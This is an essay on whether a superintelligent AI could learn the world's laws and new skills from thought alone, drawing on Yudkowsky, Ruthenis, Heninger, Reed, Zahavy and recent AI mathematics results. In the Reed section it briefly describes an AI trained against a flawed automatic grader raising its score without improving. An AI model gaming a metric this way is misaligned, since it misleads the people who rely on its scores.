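The strongest claim about simulation is that a capable enough AI would work out how the world behaves from very little data, then succeed at new tasks on the first attempt. No existing system comes close to this, so the debate relies mainly on thought experiments and the known limits of prediction, with some indirect evidence from current models.

### Three frames of a falling apple

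The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the claim in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one per second, and each change carries one bit of information. After a month and a half, astronomers have a grid of 512 by 256 cells, and the changes stop for ten years. In that time, physicists work out that the grid could be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid fits small movements of those objects. The third shows how the movements change, and the physicists correct their equations to match. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

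Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his observations. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple. Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration, because two positions give a speed and a third shows whether the speed has changed.

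His ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. A hypothesis whose program is L bits long starts with a weight of roughly:

weight = 2^(−L)

A program 10 bits shorter than another therefore starts out about a thousand times as likely. The procedure then lowers the weight of hypotheses that fit the data badly. On average, each new bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Yudkowsky accepts this limit but points out that it still allows a lot to be learned from little data. Twenty bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a single uncompressed frame from a basic webcam contains more than seven million bits.

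Most of those bits don't help to choose between theories of gravity, according to a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but a video of two apples falling side by side seems to show the opposite, because they don't visibly move closer together. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, it would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, but he needed a very heavy ball, a delicate hanging balance and an enclosure to keep out air currents.

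The apples' downward motion also has many possible explanations. There could be an enormous mass below the picture, the ground could pull on everything equally, or the camera could be on an accelerating spaceship. Finding evidence that favors general relativity over Newton's theory is harder still. One classic difference is a shift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found only through long and precise observation. Titotal illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity. An AI that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were produced.

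Titotal interprets the claim to mean that the AI would consider these theories likely. But Yudkowsky adds that general relativity might not be the leading hypothesis, and on that weaker reading he may be right. Einstein's equations are short when written in terms of curved geometry, so a mind that listed every simple theory would eventually list them. But the list would also contain a huge number of rival theories that fit the three frames equally well. The AI could not rely on general relativity to correct a satellite's clock, for example, until further observations had ruled out the rivals. Solomonoff induction also requires unlimited computing power.

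Real systems are much further from this ideal. One network predicted orbits without learning Newton's law. MIT reports that when the same researchers tried simpler examples, models recovered the underlying system in the very simplest ones but quickly became less able to do so as complexity increased.

### Does practice only reveal the rules?

An AI that has read the internet doesn't need to deduce general relativity, because it can look it up. It still has to turn what it knows into successful action. In *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that this doesn't require practice either. His argument runs roughly as follows:

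1. A skill consists of rules about which actions are likely to achieve a goal in a given environment.
2. The goal and the structure of the environment determine which actions those are.
3. Practice therefore helps only by revealing the structure of the environment.
4. Anyone who already knows the structure can work out the skill without practice.
5. A superintelligence would be very good at this kind of reasoning, so it could succeed in unfamiliar fields on its first try.

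Suppose you have forgotten tic-tac-toe and someone explains the rules again. Ruthenis says you would see immediately that the centre is a good place to start, without playing any practice games. Four of the eight winning lines run through the centre, compared with three through each corner and two through each of the other squares.

Practice can be useful even to someone who knows an environment's structure perfectly. The rules of chess fit on a page, but knowing them doesn't make anyone a good player. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, started with only the rules and became extremely strong by playing millions of games against itself. The games helped because AlphaZero could store what it learned about good positions instead of calculating everything from scratch at each move, even though they taught it nothing new about the rules.

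AlphaZero practised entirely inside a computer, so its practice was arguably a form of thought. On that view, an AI doesn't need contact with the outside world once the structure of a problem is clear, but the thinking may take an enormous amount of computation. A robot that practises in a learned world model has the additional problem that the model may be wrong.

Ruthenis acknowledges that nobody is given a complete set of rules outside games, and that practice is often the most efficient way to learn how an environment works. One reader objected that he had given no example of a major technology developed without trial and error. He replied that engineers could in principle run small experiments on other things and then build a rocket that works the first time, although this would usually cost far more than testing rockets.

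With this reply, he gives up the idea that thought can entirely replace experiments. He now claims only that the experiments don't have to resemble the final task, which is much easier to defend. Craik's engineer could know that a bridge would bear a train without building trial bridges, but only because other people had already measured the strength of steel.

### When the equation is too hard to solve

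Physicists have known the main law for ordinary materials, the Schrödinger equation, for a century. It describes how electrons behave in atoms and molecules, and in principle it determines properties such as the colour of a dye. But electrons repel one another, so a program can't work out each one separately. An exact description, called a wavefunction, needs a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons.

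Suppose you divide space into a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, which gives 1,000 possible positions. One electron then requires 1,000 numbers. Two require 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, because each position of the first can occur with any position of the second. For N electrons:

numbers to store = 1,000^N

The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Their wavefunction on this grid would require 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are identical, so a program can skip many duplicate arrangements, but far too many remain for any computer.

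Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point, which takes only 1,000 numbers on this grid however many electrons there are. But nobody has an exact, practical formula for calculating the energy from the density, so part of it has to be an estimate. This matters for the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, which determines the colour of an LED. The simplest common version of the theory often predicts a gap half the true size or smaller. A more accurate method, known as GW, can still be off by around 10 percent for simple crystals, and its cost rises faster with the number of electrons. If the cheaper method takes a minute for 100 electrons, typical growth rates give times like these:

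| Electrons | Cheaper method (cost grows as N³) | More accurate method (cost grows as N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A superintelligence might find better approximations, and quantum computers may eventually handle some of these problems efficiently. Insight can also make an impossible calculation unnecessary. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who set out in 1983 to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in thin layers. No computer could directly calculate the behaviour of so many interacting electrons. Laughlin instead guessed a wavefunction with the right symmetry, and won a Nobel Prize for it.

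So the exponential amount of computation needed for exact calculation is a weaker barrier than it first appears. But Laughlin was explaining an effect that other physicists had already measured, so he could check his guess against their results. For a material that nobody has made yet, the quickest way to check a clever guess may be to make some and measure it. A real sample also contains impurities, and you can't work out which ones from the Schrödinger equation.

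### What AlphaFold had to learn from

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is good evidence that a system can avoid an impractical calculation. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and simulating the fold atom by atom takes an enormous amount of computation. AlphaFold instead learned regularities in the shapes of other proteins, and in 2020 its second version predicted many new shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them.

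Ruthenis uses this success to defend his argument. He says the available data already contained the information needed to predict the shapes, and people had failed to extract it. He sees no strong reason to think nanotechnology, the design of machines the size of molecules, is different.

AlphaFold learned from an archive of well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had been measuring since the 1970s. It also used the sequences of related proteins, which contain evidence about which variations had survived evolution. AlphaFold could replace many further experiments only because scientists had already done so many. Nobody has a comparable archive of molecular machines.

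Drug designers also need to know more than a protein's shape. The drug has to reach the right tissue, work there and leave the rest of the body unharmed. Another reader of Ruthenis's essay pointed out that drug companies already use machine learning to choose promising molecules, and most of these still fail in tests. AlphaFold supports the view that more thought can extract much more from old experiments, but it is weak evidence that thought will be enough in fields with hardly any experiments to draw on.

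### Twelve bounces

Prediction can fail even when the laws are simple and the calculation is easy. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger considers a ball bouncing between three round discs on a flat, frictionless table. Each disc has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gap between discs is 5 centimetres.

Imagine two parallel paths the ball might take, a tiny distance d apart. They meet the curved edge of a disc at slightly different points, where the direction of the surface differs by an angle of at least d/R. A bounce doubles this difference, so the two paths leave the disc at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, the distance between them is at least:

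L × 2d/R = (2 × 5/2) × d = 5d

The uncertainty about the ball's position therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁸. If you knew the starting position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, you would be uncertain by at least 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so you couldn't tell whether the ball would hit the next one.

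Better measurements help surprisingly little. A camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre allows useful predictions for about three bounces, and making it a million times more precise adds fewer than nine bounces. Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics, but the theory allows the centre of a heavy ball to have a much more definite position. By a rough calculation, the true limit would be a little over 20 bounces. His main conclusion still holds, since no amount of intelligence would extend useful predictions to 30 bounces.

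Chaos limits what a superintelligence could predict more than what it could do. Heninger notes that professional pinball players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. Sometimes a planner can also make a chaotic system predictable by controlling it. A double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from another, normally swings erratically, but shaking its pivot fast enough can hold it upright. The average outcome may also be predictable even when a single outcome isn't. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year, but a farmer can plan for a typical summer.

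A real pinball table also has worn bumpers and slight dents, and an AI that has seen only a photograph of the table doesn't know where they all are. A reader of *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* argued that even a superintelligence would need to collect data from that particular table, although far less than a human player needs. It could roll the ball across the surface from several directions, film it and calculate the rest. Ruthenis replied that this supports his view, because sensors could collect the data without any practice at playing. Both are right, since the AI might never have to play a game but someone would still have to examine the table. They disagree partly about whether examining it counts as experience.

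### Tasks that nobody has recorded

The flaws in a pinball table can at least be measured, but Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the data needed for most valuable tasks doesn't exist yet. He wrote the essay in May against the idea that AI systems could automate AI research, improve themselves inside a data centre and emerge superhuman at everything else.

Reed's first reason is that most text describes tasks without recording how anyone performed them. Programming is an exception, because the code people publish is the product of the work. Most text about running a company or negotiating with an armed group is advice and commentary. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program from chess commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. His argument applies even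 more strongly to bodily skills such as keeping a bicycle upright, which people can't fully put into words.

An AI could try to generate its own practice, but it would need a way to tell whether it was improving. Reed notes that on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A system trained against such a grader could keep raising its score without getting better at the job. His title refers to this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

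Reed's next argument, which he calls more fundamental but also more speculative, is that some human preferences do not exist until people choose. He calls this point Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, but notes that another economist, Ludwig von Mises, made it first. For example, a town's residents may never have thought about whether they would use a late-night bakery, and what they decide will depend on the smell, the queue and whether their friends go. In that case their preference forms only when the bakery opens, so an AI cannot infer it from older data.

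This argument seems right about some new products but too strong as a general rule. GPT-6 Astra has forecast the results of unpublished economics experiments, including some on purchases, considerably better than a simple benchmark. People often react to something new much as they reacted to similar things before. The bakery's owner could make a reasonable estimate from what happened in other towns, and would be most likely to be wrong if the idea had no close precedent.

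Reed also considers whether an AI could start out inexperienced but learn extremely fast on the job. He doubts that anyone could design such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is the weakest part of his case, because a method of learning might carry over from programming and mathematics to other work even if the skills themselves don't. He calls his own claims "bombastic" and some of them guesses. He also expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, once AI systems have worked throughout the economy and collected the data they now lack.

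### Einstein's lift

Einstein reached general relativity largely by thinking, so scientific discovery may seem better suited to pure thought. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind uses Einstein's case to argue that language models could not have done the same.

Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from given assumptions, induction is finding general patterns in many examples, and abduction is inventing an explanation for something puzzling. He thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but that it lacks the kind of abduction that produces new axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory.

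He argues that induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory already made almost entirely accurate predictions. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all objects equally, as Newton's theory requires. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had blamed it on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had little error to prompt a new theory of space and time.

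Einstein's breakthrough in 1907 came from imagining that someone falling freely from a roof would feel no gravity. Conversely, a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, and made this an axiom. Zahavy believes Einstein could do this because he knew what falling and being pushed feel like, whereas a language model has only the words. He suggests that interactive world models such as Genie could supply the missing experience by letting an AI run its own thought experiments.

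Zahavy's claim is narrower than the title suggests. He denies that language models can invent a cause for which no description exists, but he accepts that an AI might notice that two established theories contradict each other, and that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest. That would have helped Einstein considerably, because in 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, wrongly rejected them and lost two years. Zahavy also concedes that language models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*.

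It isn't clear that Einstein's lift thought experiment required bodily sensation. Its key premise is that all objects fall at the same rate, which physicists had written down long before 1907. Titotal's list of rival explanations for a falling apple includes an accelerating spaceship, which is essentially Einstein's lift, and you can compare the spaceship with ordinary gravity without feeling either. Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but a person's account of how they had an idea is limited evidence of what the idea required.

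Zahavy doesn't test his claim either. One test would be to train a model only on writing from before 1907 and see whether it could arrive at the equivalence principle. Current models are unsuitable because their training text describes Einstein's lift many times. Many have also trained on images, so if a text-only model failed, that would not tell us much about them.

World models may not be the remedy he hopes for. Ordinary video includes very few lifts in deep space, and Kang and colleagues found that video models copy the closest training example instead of applying a law when a situation falls outside their training range. A physics engine would show the objects reaching the floor, but only because its programmer gave it laws of motion that already imply this. Einstein's thought experiment worked because he recognised the importance of something that the known facts implied. An AI would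 need to do the same, whatever it used to picture the lift.

### Why proofs don't settle questions about the world

In the autumn of 2026, AI models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) that a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, and that a computer has checked the proof's roughly 17 million lines of code. These results show that AI can do more than repeat or recombine what people have already worked out.

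Theoretical physicists have seen similar progress. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 results that physicists had found but never published, each of which would take a leading expert about a day to derive. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for less than $3 each on average. It initially seemed to have missed several more, but when the researchers showed it the human solutions, it found subtle mistakes in them. The answers had never been online, so the model could not have recalled them.

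This is the best evidence for Ruthenis's view that someone who knows the structure of a domain can work out the rest. In mathematics, the axioms and rules of logic are the entire environment, so there is nothing outside them to measure. But the models did have help from experience, because they had practised on many other problems. Frank (2026) also points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that people supplied both the questions and the history of earlier work on them.

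A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the world. One of OpenAI's proofs establishes that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined, but the evidence that nature follows such a theory comes from particle accelerators. For quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, the experiments needed are far beyond current technology. *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026) points out that an AI could produce a consistent theory that nobody can test, and that AI has not yet led a major discovery in physics.

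General relativity depended on both reasoning and observation. Bernhard Riemann developed the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s without experiments, and his mathematics would have been just as correct if gravity had nothing to do with curvature. Astronomers needed observations to find out whether Einstein was right to apply it to gravity. During a solar eclipse in 1919, they photographed stars that appeared close to the sun and found that its gravity had bent their light by roughly the amount he had predicted.
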